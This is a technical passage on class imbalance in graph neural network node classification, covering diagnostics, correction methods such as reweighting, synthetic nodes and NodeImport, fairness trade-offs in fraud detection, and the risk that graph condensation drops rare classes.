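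Suppose six accounts form a chain, each a friend of the next, where the sixth is a labelled spammer and $\alpha$ is 0.15. The only labelled genuine account scores 0.09 if it is second in the chain and 0.15 if it is fourth. If it is fourth, the model would learn about genuine accounts from one that is close to the spammer.

Across 50 randomly chosen training sets, total conflict and the accuracy of a GCN had a correlation of −0.618. Conflict therefore accounts for about 38% of the variation in accuracy between training sets, if the relationship is linear. Chen and colleagues also drew 100 training sets for each graph and picked the three with the most conflict. With 20 labelled papers in every class of Cora, a GCN's weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, was 76.5% on the high-conflict sets and 79.1% on random ones. Since the classes had equal numbers of labels, the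 difference is probably due to the placement of the labelled nodes. ReNode, which gives less weight to labelled nodes with high conflict, recovered most of the difference.

This harm is much smaller than the harm from unequal label counts. In the same paper, a GCN trained on about 5% of Cora had a macro-F1 of 77.8% when all classes had equal numbers of labels, 60.9% when the large classes had five times as many labels as the small ones, and 41.0% when they had ten times as many.

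On Pubmed, the macro-F1 was 74.7% with 20 labels per class. It was only 61.0% with 5% of all papers labelled at a ratio of 5 to 1, although each small class then had about 140 labels, seven times as many. The extra labels did not make up for the imbalance, so an auditor should check the ratio between classes as well as the number of labels in each.

The placement of labelled nodes can matter more in other graphs. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Position-aware Structure Learning for Graph Topology-imbalance*, generated a graph of 3,000 nodes in four classes and drew the labelled nodes from it ten times. Accuracy differed by up to 15.42 points between draws.

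Totoro measures only conflict, and Liu and colleagues point out that Chen's paper never formally defines insufficiency. Sun and colleagues supply a measure, the reaching coefficient. For each unlabelled node, it averages over the labelled nodes of the same class

$$1-\frac{\log(\text{steps to the labelled node})}{\log(\text{longest distance in the graph})}$$

and then averages over all unlabelled nodes. If the longest distance is 16 steps, a labelled node counts 1 when it is next door, 0.75 at two steps and 0.5 at four.

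Chen and colleagues found that conflict harmed GCN most and GAT least, probably because GAT can give misleading neighbours less weight. Totoro assumes homophily, and it provides little information about graphs with poor connectivity, such as CiteSeer, or with extremely few labels, because walks from different labelled nodes then rarely meet.

### Rare structures, ambiguous nodes and assimilation

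A class can also be unbalanced internally. *TopoImb* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of molecules that cause mutations, some because they contain an NO₂ group and others because they contain an NH₂ group. In the Mutag dataset, the NO₂ molecules are far more common. A model can learn the common pattern and miss the rare one but still have high recall for the class as a whole. For example, if 90 spammers befriend strangers one by one and 10 run a closed ring of fake accounts, a model that catches 88 of the first kind and 2 of the second has a recall of 90%.

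Weighting the spam class more heavily may not help here, because the common kind of spam gets the extra weight too. Zhao and colleagues tested this on an artificial graph with known structural groups. Class reweighting raised the average accuracy over these groups from 73.4% to 73.8%. Their method, which searches for badly learned structures and gives them more weight, reached 75.2%. ReNode reached 72.9%, slightly below a plain GCN. The gains were smaller on DBLP, a citation network, where local structure is probably less informative about a paper's topic.

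Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Imbalance in Semi-Supervised Node Classification*, look at the representations instead of the graph. They scale every representation $\tilde h_u$ to length one and give each unlabelled node $u$ the score

$$G(u)=\frac{\lVert \tilde h_u-\tilde\mu_{y_u}\rVert^2}{\sum_{a\neq b}\lVert\tilde\mu_a-\tilde\mu_b\rVert^2}$$

where $\tilde\mu_a$ is the centre of class $a$ and $y_u$ is the node's true class. The score is high for nodes far from their own centre when the centres are close together. Yan and colleagues are mainly concerned with nodes that lie about equally far from several centres, since pseudo-labels for these are unreliable. Strictly, the formula doesn't identify them, because a node far from every centre also scores high.

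They prove that the average score of small-class nodes rises with the imbalance ratio if the features and class centres stay fixed. In their plots for Cora, training a GNN on imbalanced labels scattered the small classes and pushed them towards other classes, but the same training hardly changed them in a network that ignores edges. This supports the idea that message passing adds to the damage. Two-dimensional plots of representations can distort distances, so I would give more weight to a comparison of recall.

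*GraphSB* (Zhu, Rui and Wang, 2025) gives the most mathematical account of assimilation, in which small-class representations drift towards those of the large class. It uses the same kind of random graph as Liu and colleagues. Its worked example has the same proportions as the spam example above, with a 10-to-1 class ratio and a fivefold preference for one's own class. Each layer shrinks the distance between the class averages to about 31% of its previous value. If the small class starts at −1 and the large class at +1, their averages are +0.33 and +0.96 after one layer and +0.75 and +0.95 after two.

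Even with classes of equal size and the same preferences, each layer would shrink the distance between the class averages to 67% of its previous value, so imbalance is only part of the cause. The noise also shrinks when nodes average over many neighbours, and trained weights can stretch the remaining distance, so a small gap between averages doesn't make the classes inseparable. The theory is best read as a warning about deep GNNs.

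A revised version of *GraphSB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that large-class nodes have more neighbours, 3.4 times as many in this example. A class gap can therefore appear as a degree gap. Both versions include a theorem that the small class's share of the training gradient falls in proportion to the imbalance ratio. The proof essentially amounts to counting nodes, so the theorem describes the familiar dominance of large classes in the loss, and equal label counts would remove most of it.

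These accounts largely agree that neighbours of other classes weaken the evidence about small-class nodes. TopoImb is the exception, since a rare structure can be hard to learn even if all its neighbours share its class. They differ in where they lead an auditor to expect errors:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Unequal label counts | Recall rises when the small class gets more labels or more weight |
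| Influence conflict | Recall changes when different nodes get the labels, even if the counts stay equal |
| Influence insufficiency | Errors are concentrated among nodes far from labels of their own class |
| Rare structures (TopoImb) | Errors are concentrated in certain structures, even in large classes |
| Geometric imbalance | Errors are concentrated among nodes between class centres, and a model without edges has fewer such nodes |
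| Assimilation (GraphSB) | The recall of small classes falls as the GNN gets more layers |

Geometric imbalance and assimilation describe what happens to the representations, so they are compatible with any of the other explanations. Nearly all the evidence comes from homophilic graphs, where neighbours usually share a class. Neighbours of another class can also be informative, as in a marketplace where buyers connect only to sellers.

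### When a class gap is unjust

Nodes with different degrees might deserve equally good predictions, but nodes in different classes differ in what the model is trying to predict, and members of the small class may have no claim to being recognised. Low recall on the small class harms patients with a rare disease, because the model misses their diagnosis, but it doesn't harm spammers whom a filter misses.

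*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Domeniconi and colleagues, 2019) describes a graph of more than 200,000 Bitcoin transactions, released by the cryptocurrency analysis company Elliptic. The task is to predict which transactions are illicit. According to Elliptic's later paper, *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024), about 2% of the transactions are labelled illicit and 21% licit, and more than three-quarters have no label. Among the labelled transactions, licit ones outnumber illicit ones by roughly 10 to 1.

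For every 100,000 transactions, that means 2,000 illicit and 21,000 licit ones with labels. The performance figures in this comparison are invented:

| Setting | Illicit transactions caught | Licit transactions flagged | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,600 (80%) | 1,050 (5%) | 15 points |
| Strict | 1,800 (90%) | 3,150 (15%) | 5 points |

The strict setting has the smaller class gap. It catches 200 more illicit transactions but also stops 2,100 more legitimate ones, about ten for each extra catch. Missed cases harm the victims of the crimes behind the money, while false alarms harm customers whose payments or accounts are frozen, some of whom can't easily switch to another provider. Weber and colleagues note that money-laundering rules already drive financial exclusion among people on the socioeconomic and international margins.

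Researchers who build fraud detectors tend to stress the missed cases. *Improving Fraud Detection via Hierarchical Attention-based Graph Neural Network* (2022), for instance, calls recall the most important metric in practice. Recall matters to victims, but it doesn't measure how many honest customers are wrongly flagged. Closing the gap in recall is therefore a poor goal, since a platform can do it just by flagging more people. A better test is whether any detector could catch as many criminals while stopping fewer honest customers. If so, the extra false alarms are avoidable and hard to justify.

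The Elliptic figures call for some caution. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) warns that Bitcoin transactions may differ from bank transactions, and *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (2026) cites a paper on the dataset whose title ends "and Why It Is Wrong". A platform should estimate both kinds of error on its own customers.

### An order for the checks

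The easiest check is to count the labels in each class and the unlabelled nodes. Published figures can differ depending on the version of the data. For the Amazon review graph, a standard test of fraud detection, *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020) reports a fraud share of 9.5% and *Addressing Noise and Stochasticity in Fraud Detection for Service Networks* (2025) reports 6.87%. If moderators chose which accounts to label, the class ratio among the labelled accounts may also be far from the true ratio.

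Next comes recall for each class, with its uncertainty, since rare classes have few test nodes. The confusion matrix then shows where the missed nodes go. Suppose the platform also wants to find hacked accounts:

| True class | Called genuine | Called spam | Called hacked | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine (900) | 880 | 10 | 10 | 98% |
| Spam (60) | 24 | 34 | 2 | 57% |
| Hacked (40) | 10 | 16 | 14 | 35% |

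The model labelled most of the missed spam accounts as the largest class, which could happen either because that class dominates the loss or because of neighbour mixing. It labelled most of the missed hacked accounts as spam, another small class. Hacked accounts probably behave like spam accounts, so better features may improve their recall more than extra weight in the loss. With only 40 hacked accounts, the recall of 35% has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points.

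The auditor can then count the neighbours of each class for every small-class node with a known label. *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (2024) did this for labelled neighbours in three fraud graphs, Yelp, Amazon and T-Finance, and found far fewer fraudulent neighbours than benign ones. These counts can also reveal camouflage. For one type of link between Amazon reviewers, the 2020 paper on camouflaged fraudsters found an average similarity of 0.71 between neighbours' features but only 0.03 between their labels.

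If recall is 80% for spammers with mostly spam friends and 40% for those with mostly genuine friends, mixing is a likely cause. If it is about 50% for both, the label counts are a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues found that the damage in Pubmed was concentrated in a small fraction of small-class nodes, so an average over the class may hide it. Training a model without edges is also a useful test, as it is for a degree gap. On the Elliptic data, Weber and colleagues got better results from a random forest, a standard method for tabular data, than from a GCN.

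Distance from the labelled nodes comes last because it takes the most work to check. The auditor can measure how many steps each node is from the nearest labelled node of its own class, then compare each class's recall at one, two, and three or more steps. Liu and colleagues looked for nodes whose only labelled neighbours belong to other classes. In Pubmed, these made up 4.0% of the small class and 0.4% of the large one. Despite this tenfold difference, misclassifying all of these nodes would lower the small class's recall by at most 4 points.

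To test whether the placement of labels matters, the auditor can keep the number of labels in each class fixed, choose different nodes to label, and retrain, perhaps ten times. If recall for spam ranges from 45% to 70%, far more than it varies between random seeds with the same labels, the platform should think about which accounts its moderators label. If recall stays near 57%, labelling the same number of different accounts is unlikely to help.

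## Correcting class imbalance

If a filter misses spam because moderators have labelled few spammers, the simplest fix is to give each labelled spammer more weight in training. Other methods generate synthetic spammers, add connections around the real ones, or select the most useful training accounts. In published comparisons, their gains over reweighting range from zero to more than 30 points. Much of that variation probably comes from how well researchers applied the reweighting.

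### Weighting the loss

Inverse-frequency weighting multiplies each labelled node's term in the loss by the average class size divided by the size of the node's own class. With 20 labelled genuine accounts and 2 labelled spammers, the average is 11, so each genuine account gets a weight of 11/20 = 0.55 and each spammer gets 11/2 = 5.5. Both classes then have a total weight of 11, and the model can no longer reach a low loss by classifying every account as genuine. But the weights add no information, so if one of the two spammers is unusual, half of what the model learns about spam still comes from that account.

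PC Softmax corrects a model's predictions after training. It subtracts the logarithm of each class's label count from that class's score. In this example, it lowers the genuine score by 3.00 and the spam score by 0.69, which divides the odds of "genuine" by 10. An account with an 80% predicted probability of being genuine drops to 29%, so the filter flags it. As with changing the cut-off, the filter catches more spam but also flags more genuine users.

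ReNode, the method that Chen and colleagues built on their measure of influence conflict, also considers where each labelled node is in the graph. It ranks all labelled nodes from the least conflict to the most and gives node $v$ the weight

$$w_v = w_{min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{max}-w_{min})\left(1+\cos\left(\frac{\text{rank}(v)}{|\mathcal{L}|}\,\pi\right)\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{L}|$ is the number of labelled nodes. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5 and 22 labelled accounts, the account with the least conflict gets 1.49, the eleventh gets 1 and the last gets 0.5. When the classes are unequal, ReNode multiplies this by the class weight.

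The two weights can work against each other. Spammers tend to be friends mostly with genuine accounts, so the two labelled spammers may well have the most conflict. If they rank last, their total weight is about 5.5, compared with 11.3 for the genuine accounts, which removes half the benefit of the class weights.

With equal numbers of labels in every class, ReNode raised a GCN's macro-F1 by 0.7 to 1.4 points on the five graphs that Chen and colleagues tested. To see what it adds when the classes are unequal, it helps to compare it with plain reweighting. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *NodeImport*, ran both, along with GraphENS and the new method that gives the paper its name, which are both described below. The largest class had 50 times as many labels as the smallest, and they trained each GCN ten times. The table gives balanced accuracy:

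| Graph | No correction | Reweighting | ReNode | GraphENS | NodeImport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.4% | 81.7% | 81.2% | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| CiteSeer | 51.8% | 61.0% | 60.5% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Pubmed | 52.1% | 81.1% | 80.9% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Amazon-Photo | 78.1% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 91.8% |
| Amazon-Computers | 66.9% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 90.8% |

Reweighting gained between 6 and 29 points and also raised overall accuracy on all five graphs. ReNode stayed within half a point of reweighting on every graph, so accounting for the position of the labelled nodes added almost nothing. PC Softmax came within two points of reweighting on every graph without changing training.

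Chen, He and colleagues also tested BAT, the correction that Liu, Qiu and colleagues based on their analysis of neighbour mixing. BAT changes the graph but not the label counts, and it gained at most 2.6 points over no correction. On these graphs, correcting for the label counts therefore matters far more than correcting the mixing alone.

### Inventing small-class nodes

GraphSMOTE (2021) adds new nodes to the small class to make the classes more even. It places each new node on the line between the representations of two labelled nodes of that class. If two spammers have the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the new node lies 0.3 of the way from the first to the second, it gets 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3). With only two labelled spammers, every new one lies on the same line, so a real spammer at (0.9, 0.9) would still look unlike any spammer in the training data.

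The new node also needs friends, because a GNN classifies a node partly from its neighbours. If the method connected it only to other spammers, it would receive an average message of −1, whereas a real spammer in the earlier example has 5 spam friends and 10 genuine ones on average and receives +0.33. The model would then train on spammers that are much easier to spot than the real ones. Copying an existing spammer's friends avoids this, but the model then sees the same neighbourhood repeatedly. GraphSMOTE instead trains an edge predictor on the real graph to choose the new node's neighbours, though in a graph with few spammers the predictor has few examples of how they connect.

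GraphENS addresses the problem of repeated neighbourhoods. A model with a handful of labelled spammers can memorise exactly who their friends are, which doesn't help it identify other spammers. To create a new node, GraphENS merges the neighbourhood of a small-class node with that of another node from any class. It blends the two nodes' features, hides some of the features that matter most to the model's predictions, and draws the new node's neighbours from both neighbourhoods. With two labelled spammers, GraphSMOTE has only one pair to combine. If there are also 20 labelled genuine accounts, GraphENS has 40 additional pairs.

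*GraphIFE* lists the share of papers that several methods recognised in each class of Cora, when the largest class had about 100 times as many labels as the smallest. Most of the figures come from an earlier paper on GraphSHA, another method that invents nodes. Averaging each method's seven recalls gives its balanced accuracy:

| Method | Smallest class | Second smallest | Largest class | Average of all seven |
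|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicating small-class nodes | 12.5% | 58.2% | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| GraphSMOTE | 22.2% | 66.4% | 89.4% | 68.8% |
| Reweighting | 32.9% | 70.9% | 87.9% | 72.3% |
| ReNode | 35.9% | 73.6% | 88.1% | 73.8% |
| GraphENS | 37.7% | 72.2% | 82.3% | 71.2% |
| GraphIFE | 34.3% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 72.1% |

GraphSMOTE did better than simple duplication but worse than reweighting. The gap between duplication and reweighting is a little surprising, since duplicating a node ten times has nearly the same effect on the loss as giving it ten times the weight. It probably comes from details such as how the copies connect to the graph. GraphENS did best on the smallest class but scored more than five points lower than reweighting on the largest. Every method recognised less than 40% of the smallest class.

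GraphENS also takes far more time and memory to train. On Pubmed, it raised a GCN's training time from 62 seconds to 5 minutes 38 seconds and its peak GPU memory from about 3 MB to 1.5 GB.

### Choosing what to build from

Balancing 20 genuine accounts against 2 spammers takes 18 synthetic spammers, which would make up 90% of the spam class. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the synthetic share would be 99%. *GraphIFE* found that synthetic nodes contributed most of the small classes' loss late in training under every method tested except GraphSMOTE. Any systematic flaw in the synthetic nodes therefore becomes a large part of what the model learns.

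Synthetic nodes can easily resemble real ones without adding anything new. *GraphIFE* compared the distributions of real and synthetic node representations and found that GraphSMOTE's nodes were the closest match on Pubmed, yet GraphSMOTE had a low macro-F1.

GraphIFE keeps the synthetic nodes and tries to make the model less sensitive to their flaws. One part of the network is trained to extract features that stay stable across real and synthetic nodes. A second part is trained to extract features that vary with a node's surroundings and are only weakly related to its class, and GraphIFE mixes some of these back in as noise during training. GraphIFE also compares each node with the average representation of its class and gives nodes with below-average similarity more weight in the loss. If the average similarity in the class is 0.8 and a node's is 0.5, the node's weight rises from 1 to 1.3.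 On Pubmed, GraphIFE used about three times as much memory as GraphENS.

Zeng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Pure Node Selection for Imbalanced Graph Node Classification*, noticed that GraphENS's results depended on the random seed. With one seed, it built new nodes only from nodes whose neighbours mostly shared their class. With another, 40% of the small-class nodes it chose had mostly other-class neighbours, and accuracy was lower. Their remedy, PNS, excludes nodes whose purity, the share of their neighbours in the same class, is below a threshold.

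PNS raised the balanced accuracy of GraphENS with a GCN from 71.1% to 76.0% on Pubmed and from 71.3% to 72.4% on Cora. It made no difference on Amazon-Photo or Amazon-Computers. The evidence that it makes results more stable is mixed. On Pubmed, the standard error over five runs fell from 2.1 points to 0.2 with GraphSAGE but only from 1.2 to 1.1 with GCN, and it rose from 0.4 to 1.0 with GAT.

The threshold is hard to set for a class like spam. The average spammer in the earlier example has a purity of 5/15, or 33%, which would pass the threshold of 0.3 that Zeng and colleagues used for Cora but not the 0.7 they used for Pubmed. A strict threshold can therefore remove the typical members of a small class and leave only the ones that are easy to classify. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that PNS can further reduce data that is already scarce, and that too high a threshold leaves no nodes to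 build new ones from.

NodeImport judges nodes by their effect on the model. It sets aside a small group of labelled nodes with equal numbers from each class, called the meta-set. A training node is useful if learning from it would also reduce the model's error on the meta-set. Testing this directly would mean retraining for every node, so Chen, He and colleagues derived an approximation for a GNN without non-linear layers:

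$$\eta_v \approx \kappa\sum_{m} s_{vm}\,(e_m\cdot e_v)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the learning rate, and the sum runs over the nodes $m$ in the meta-set. The similarity $s_{vm}$ compares the average features of the two nodes' neighbourhoods, and $e_m$ and $e_v$ are the model's current errors (predicted probabilities minus true labels) on the two nodes. The score $\eta_v$ is high when node $v$ resembles meta-set nodes on which the model makes similar errors. NodeImport trains on node $v$ only while $\eta_v$ is positive.

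Suppose the meta-set has one genuine account and one spammer, and the model assigns their correct classes probabilities of 90% and 30%. The errors, in the order (genuine, spam), are (−0.1, 0.1) for the genuine account and (0.7, −0.7) for the spammer. Suppose also that a labelled account's neighbourhood has a similarity of 1 to the meta-set account of its own class and 0.5 to the other. This example ignores $\kappa$.

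| Labelled account | Model's prediction | Error | Score | Used in this step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | 40% spam | (0.6, −0.6) | 0.84 − 0.06 = 0.78 | Yes |
| Genuine | 90% genuine | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 − 0.07 = −0.05 | No |

The model already handles the genuine account well, and learning more from it would push its prediction for the spammer in the meta-set further towards "genuine". The choice changes as the model improves, unlike fixed class weights. The drawback is that the meta-set takes about 40% of the smallest class's labels, so a platform with five labelled spammers would have three left to train on.

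NodeImport applies the same score to synthetic nodes and to unlabelled nodes with pseudo-labels. These additions matter more than the filter on labelled nodes. On Cora, a GCN reached a balanced accuracy of 83.9% with both additions alone and 83.7% when the filter was also used. Pseudo-labels need a check like this when classes are unequal. GRAND, which uses unlabelled nodes without correcting for imbalance, lowered a GraphSAGE model's F1 on the smallest class of Cora from 53.6% to 14.8%, while reweighting raised it to 65.9% and NodeImport to 74.1%.

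### Adding edges before adding nodes

Before synthesis, GraphSB changes the neighbourhoods of nodes that the large class may be pulling away from the small one. It first predicts each node's class from the node's own features. Suppose the prediction for an account is 60% genuine and 40% spam, while its friends' predictions lean towards spam. GraphSB finds the labelled spammer most similar to this account and connects the two if they are more alike than that spammer and its existing friends are on average.

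GraphSB then spreads information through the changed graph in ten steps. In each step, a node keeps 85% of its representation and takes 15% from its neighbours, so about a fifth of the starting representation remains untouched at the end (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). This slow mixing limits the assimilation that the theory behind GraphSB predicts for deep GNNs. Finally, GraphSB creates synthetic small-class nodes with GraphMixup, an existing method.

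Wang and colleagues found that the full method was more accurate than GraphMixup alone, with 81.9% against 77.5% on Cora, 80.8% against 71.4% on Pubmed and 82.5% against 80.5% on WikiCS. Adding the two structural steps to four methods that create synthetic nodes raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on Cora, 6.6 on CiteSeer and 3.2 on Amazon-Computers.

When Wang and colleagues tested the steps separately, the new edges alone brought only marginal gains on Cora and WikiCS, so the ten-step spreading probably produced most of the improvement on those two graphs. The edges helped much more on CoraFull, a citation network with 70 classes and a severe natural imbalance. An engineer with a mildly imbalanced graph could try the spreading alone first.

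### How much of the gains survives

*GraphIFE* reports much larger advantages over reweighting than Chen, He and colleagues do. Its main results, again for balanced accuracy with a GCN, use a ratio of 100 to 1 on the citation networks and 80 to 1 on the Amazon graphs:

| Graph | No correction | Reweighting | ReNode | GraphENS | GraphIFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 64.1% | 64.9% | 63.1% | 71.3% | 74.6% |
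| CiteSeer | 47.8% | 48.1% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| Pubmed | 56.5% | 55.3% | 68.1% | 71.1% | 74.3% |
| Amazon-Photo | 46.8% | 50.1% | 77.0% | 83.4% | 86.2% |
| Amazon-Computers | 48.7% | 49.6% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

Reweighting hardly helps here, although it gained up to 29 points in the other experiments. The more severe imbalance may explain part of the difference, but the reweighted model probably also had poor settings or a different training set. ReNode multiplies the class weights used in reweighting by a modest factor for position. That factor made no visible difference in the other experiments, so it is unlikely to add 33 points on Amazon-Computers.

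The results on Cora give a second reason for doubt. GraphIFE beats reweighting by about 10 points in the main results, but the two methods have nearly the same average, 72.1% and 72.3%, in the table of recall by class, where the figures for reweighting come from the GraphSHA paper.

The paper on PNS can't settle the matter, because it shares three authors with *GraphIFE* and most of the baseline figures in the two papers are identical. Unlike *GraphIFE*, it includes PC Softmax in its main comparison. With GraphSAGE, PC Softmax reached balanced accuracies of 75.2% on Cora, 62.6% on CiteSeer and 79.0% on Pubmed, compared with 73.1%, 57.8% and 73.9% for GraphIFE. But with GCN on Amazon-Photo it reached only 45.4%, slightly less than GCN without any correction. Chen, He and colleagues got 89.8% with PC Softmax on the same graph, where the imbalance was milder. PC Softmax takes minutes to try,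 but it needs checking on each model.

Large graphs are a harder test. Ogbn-arxiv has 169,343 papers in 40 classes, and its largest class has 775 times as many training labels as its smallest. *GraphIFE* and Zeng and colleagues took the results for existing methods from the GraphSHA paper and a public leaderboard, and added their own:

| Method on Ogbn-arxiv | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
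|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.8% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Reweighting | 66.1% | 53.3% | 48.1% |
| ReNode | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.2% |
| GraphSHA | 72.1% | 53.8% | 53.1% |
| PNS without synthetic nodes | 72.3% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| GraphIFE | 72.3% | 52.1% | 53.3% |

GraphSMOTE and GraphENS ran out of memory. Reweighting raised balanced accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered overall accuracy by 5.7 points and also reduced macro-F1, which suggests that it wrongly assigned many more papers to the rare classes. GraphSHA balanced the three measures best. It builds new nodes from rare-class nodes that are hard for the model to classify, and it takes their edges only from the rare-class parent.

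Chen, He and colleagues ran the methods themselves on the same graph and measured a balanced accuracy of 44.4% with no correction, 56.5% with reweighting and 55.6% with NodeImport, but they had to leave out NodeImport's synthetic nodes to save memory. Reweighting added eight seconds to a training time of 55 minutes.

Wang and colleagues report that adding their structural steps to an uncorrected model raised its score on Ogbn-arxiv from 21.9% to 36.4%. These figures are much lower than those in the table because they trained on at most 20 papers per class and tested on 55 per class, so rare and common classes counted about equally. Their result is relevant to a platform with very few labels, while the table is relevant to one with many.

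There is much less evidence about heterophilic graphs. The main tests of NodeImport, GraphIFE, PNS and GraphSB all use citation, co-author, product or Wikipedia networks, where neighbours usually share a class. Zeng and colleagues varied homophily and the imbalance ratio together. PNS performed very poorly when homophily was 0.1, even at a ratio of only 5 to 1, but very well when homophily was 0.9 and the ratio was 100 to 1. Methods that treat neighbours from other classes as noise may do real harm in a marketplace, where those neighbours are the best evidence of a node's class.

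A platform should therefore tune reweighting and PC Softmax properly before trying anything else. If the graph is small and homophilic, NodeImport may add another one to four points. IGL-Bench runs 24 methods for imbalanced graphs on the same data splits, so it is more useful for comparing candidates than the papers that propose them.

### Rare classes among low-degree nodes

A spammer with one friend has two disadvantages, a rare class and little information from neighbours. Repairing one of them can change the other. Suppose again that friends share a class and that their scores have a mean of +1 for genuine accounts and −1 for spam, with a standard deviation of 1. There are ten genuine accounts for every spammer at each degree. The table compares the most accurate rule with one that gives both classes equal weight, as reweighting does:

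| Accounts | Most accurate rule | Equal class weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers with one friend, caught | 44% | 84% |
| Spammers with four friends, caught | 92% | 98% |
| Genuine accounts with one friend, wrongly flagged | 1.6% | 16% |
| Genuine accounts with four friends, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 2.3% |

Class weights shrink the degree gap among spammers from 48 points to 14, but they open a gap of nearly 14 points among genuine accounts, which are ten times as numerous. With the weights, genuine users with one friend are seven times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with four. An auditor who checked only spam recall would miss this new gap and conclude that the weights had fixed both problems.

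Repairing low degree can help the rare class without flagging more genuine users. If a method found three more friends of the right class for every account with one friend, those accounts would move to the rows for four friends. Under the most accurate rule, the filter would then catch 92% of the spammers among them, up from 44%, and flag fewer genuine users. Finding the right friends is difficult because, when genuine accounts outnumber spammers ten to one, a careless method will mostly connect spammers to genuine accounts.

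The overlap between rare classes and low degree also differs between graphs. In the random graphs used in GraphSB's theory, nodes in the large class have more neighbours, so correcting for the small class mostly benefits low-degree nodes. In the Tolokers graph, the platform had banned well-connected workers more often than others, so giving banned workers more weight would increase the influence of well-connected workers on the model.

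LTE4G, which Yun and colleagues proposed in 2022, addresses class imbalance and degree imbalance together. It splits the labelled nodes into four groups by class size (large or small) and degree (high or low). It trains a separate GNN, called an expert, on each group, so that no expert has to learn from a badly unbalanced mixture. Two further models, one for the large classes and one for the small classes, then learn to imitate the experts. For a new node, the method first estimates whether it belongs to a large or a small class and then uses the matching model.

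A weakness of the method is how small the groups can be. If moderators have labelled 110 accounts, and only two of the 10 spammers among them are well connected, the expert for well-connected spammers has two examples to learn from. The method also depends heavily on the first estimate, because a spammer sent to the large-class model cannot get the correct label.

The same four groups are useful for testing any repair, whether or not it uses experts. An auditor can report each group's recall before and after the repair, and how often the model wrongly assigns large-class nodes to a small class at each degree. The smallest group will need a larger test set than usual, because with only 20 well-connected spammers, a 10-point improvement could be chance.

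## How condensing a graph can widen the gaps

With the repairs described so far, the model trains on real accounts and friendships. If the platform condenses its graph first, the model trains on a few dozen or a few hundred synthetic accounts instead. Condensation can lose rare classes and unusual neighbourhoods at several points.

### Why engineers condense a graph

Condensing a graph can take hours, so it is useful mainly when engineers need to train many models on the same data. The survey *Graph Condensation* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists three such cases: choosing training settings, choosing a model's design, and updating a model as new data arrives.

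*Graph Condensation for Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced graph condensation with a method called GCond. GCond condensed the training part of Reddit from 153,932 nodes to about 150, which cut its storage from 435.5 MB to 0.4 MB. A GCN trained on the small graph reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 93.9% on the full graph.

They also trained 480 versions of APPNP, a GNN that spreads predictions over several steps, on both the condensed and the original graphs. The correlation between the two sets of accuracies was 0.76 for Cora, 0.79 for CiteSeer and 0.64 for Ogbn-arxiv. When they used a random selection of real Cora papers instead of the condensed graph, the correlation was only 0.40. A condensed graph is reasonably good for finding the design with the best overall accuracy. It may be less reliable for finding the design that works best for low-degree nodes,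 which they didn't test.

Condensation lowers accuracy more on some graphs than on others. Condensing Ogbn-arxiv to 90 synthetic nodes reduced it from 71.4% to 59.2%. That 12-point loss could be spread evenly across the papers in the graph, or it could be 61 points for a fifth of them and none for the rest.

### Sharing out the labels

GCond first fixes the number of synthetic nodes and their labels, because learning labels, features and edges together is very hard. It keeps the class proportions of the original graph. GCDM, proposed in *Graph Condensation via Receptive Field Distribution Matching* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), instead draws each synthetic label at random, with the original proportions as probabilities.

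Suppose a graph has 40 classes, as Ogbn-arxiv does, and the engineer wants 90 synthetic nodes:

| Class's share of labelled nodes | Expected synthetic nodes | Chance of getting none under random drawing | Nodes under equal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 91% | 2 or 3 |
| 0.5% | 0.45 | 64% | 2 or 3 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 40% | 2 or 3 |
| 2.5% | 2.25 | 10% | 2 or 3 |
| 10% | 9 | Below 0.01% | 2 or 3 |

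A class with 0.5% of the nodes gets none of the 90 condensed nodes in 0.995⁹⁰ ≈ 64% of random draws. A model trained on such a graph has no example of the class, so it will almost certainly never predict it, and class weights can't help. Allocating nodes in proportion to class size avoids the random draw, but the engineer still has to round the class's share of 0.45 nodes to zero or one. If the class gets one node, that node has to represent every kind of paper in it.

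Equal allocation guarantees each class at least two nodes, but it takes six or seven of the nine nodes away from a class with a 10% share. Liu, Qiu and Huang (2024), in *GCondenser*, a benchmark of condensation methods, compared proportional and equal allocation on Ogbn-arxiv with 90 nodes. They tested GCond and two faster methods. DosCond matches gradients only once, and DM matches average representations without learning any edges. Each accuracy below is the average over three ways of choosing the starting features:

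| Method | Equal allocation | Proportional allocation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCond | 57.1% | 58.2% | 1.2 points |
| DosCond | 56.2% | 59.7% | 3.5 points |
| DM | 62.7% | 64.1% | 1.4 points |

Proportional labels gave higher overall accuracy than equal allocation in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.3 points. Liu, Qiu and Huang explain that proportional labels largely preserve performance on the classes with more nodes. But they report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell from their results which classes gained or lost. Equal allocation may well have raised recall in the rare classes. Balanced accuracy or recall for each class would have settled the question.

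### Learning the features and edges

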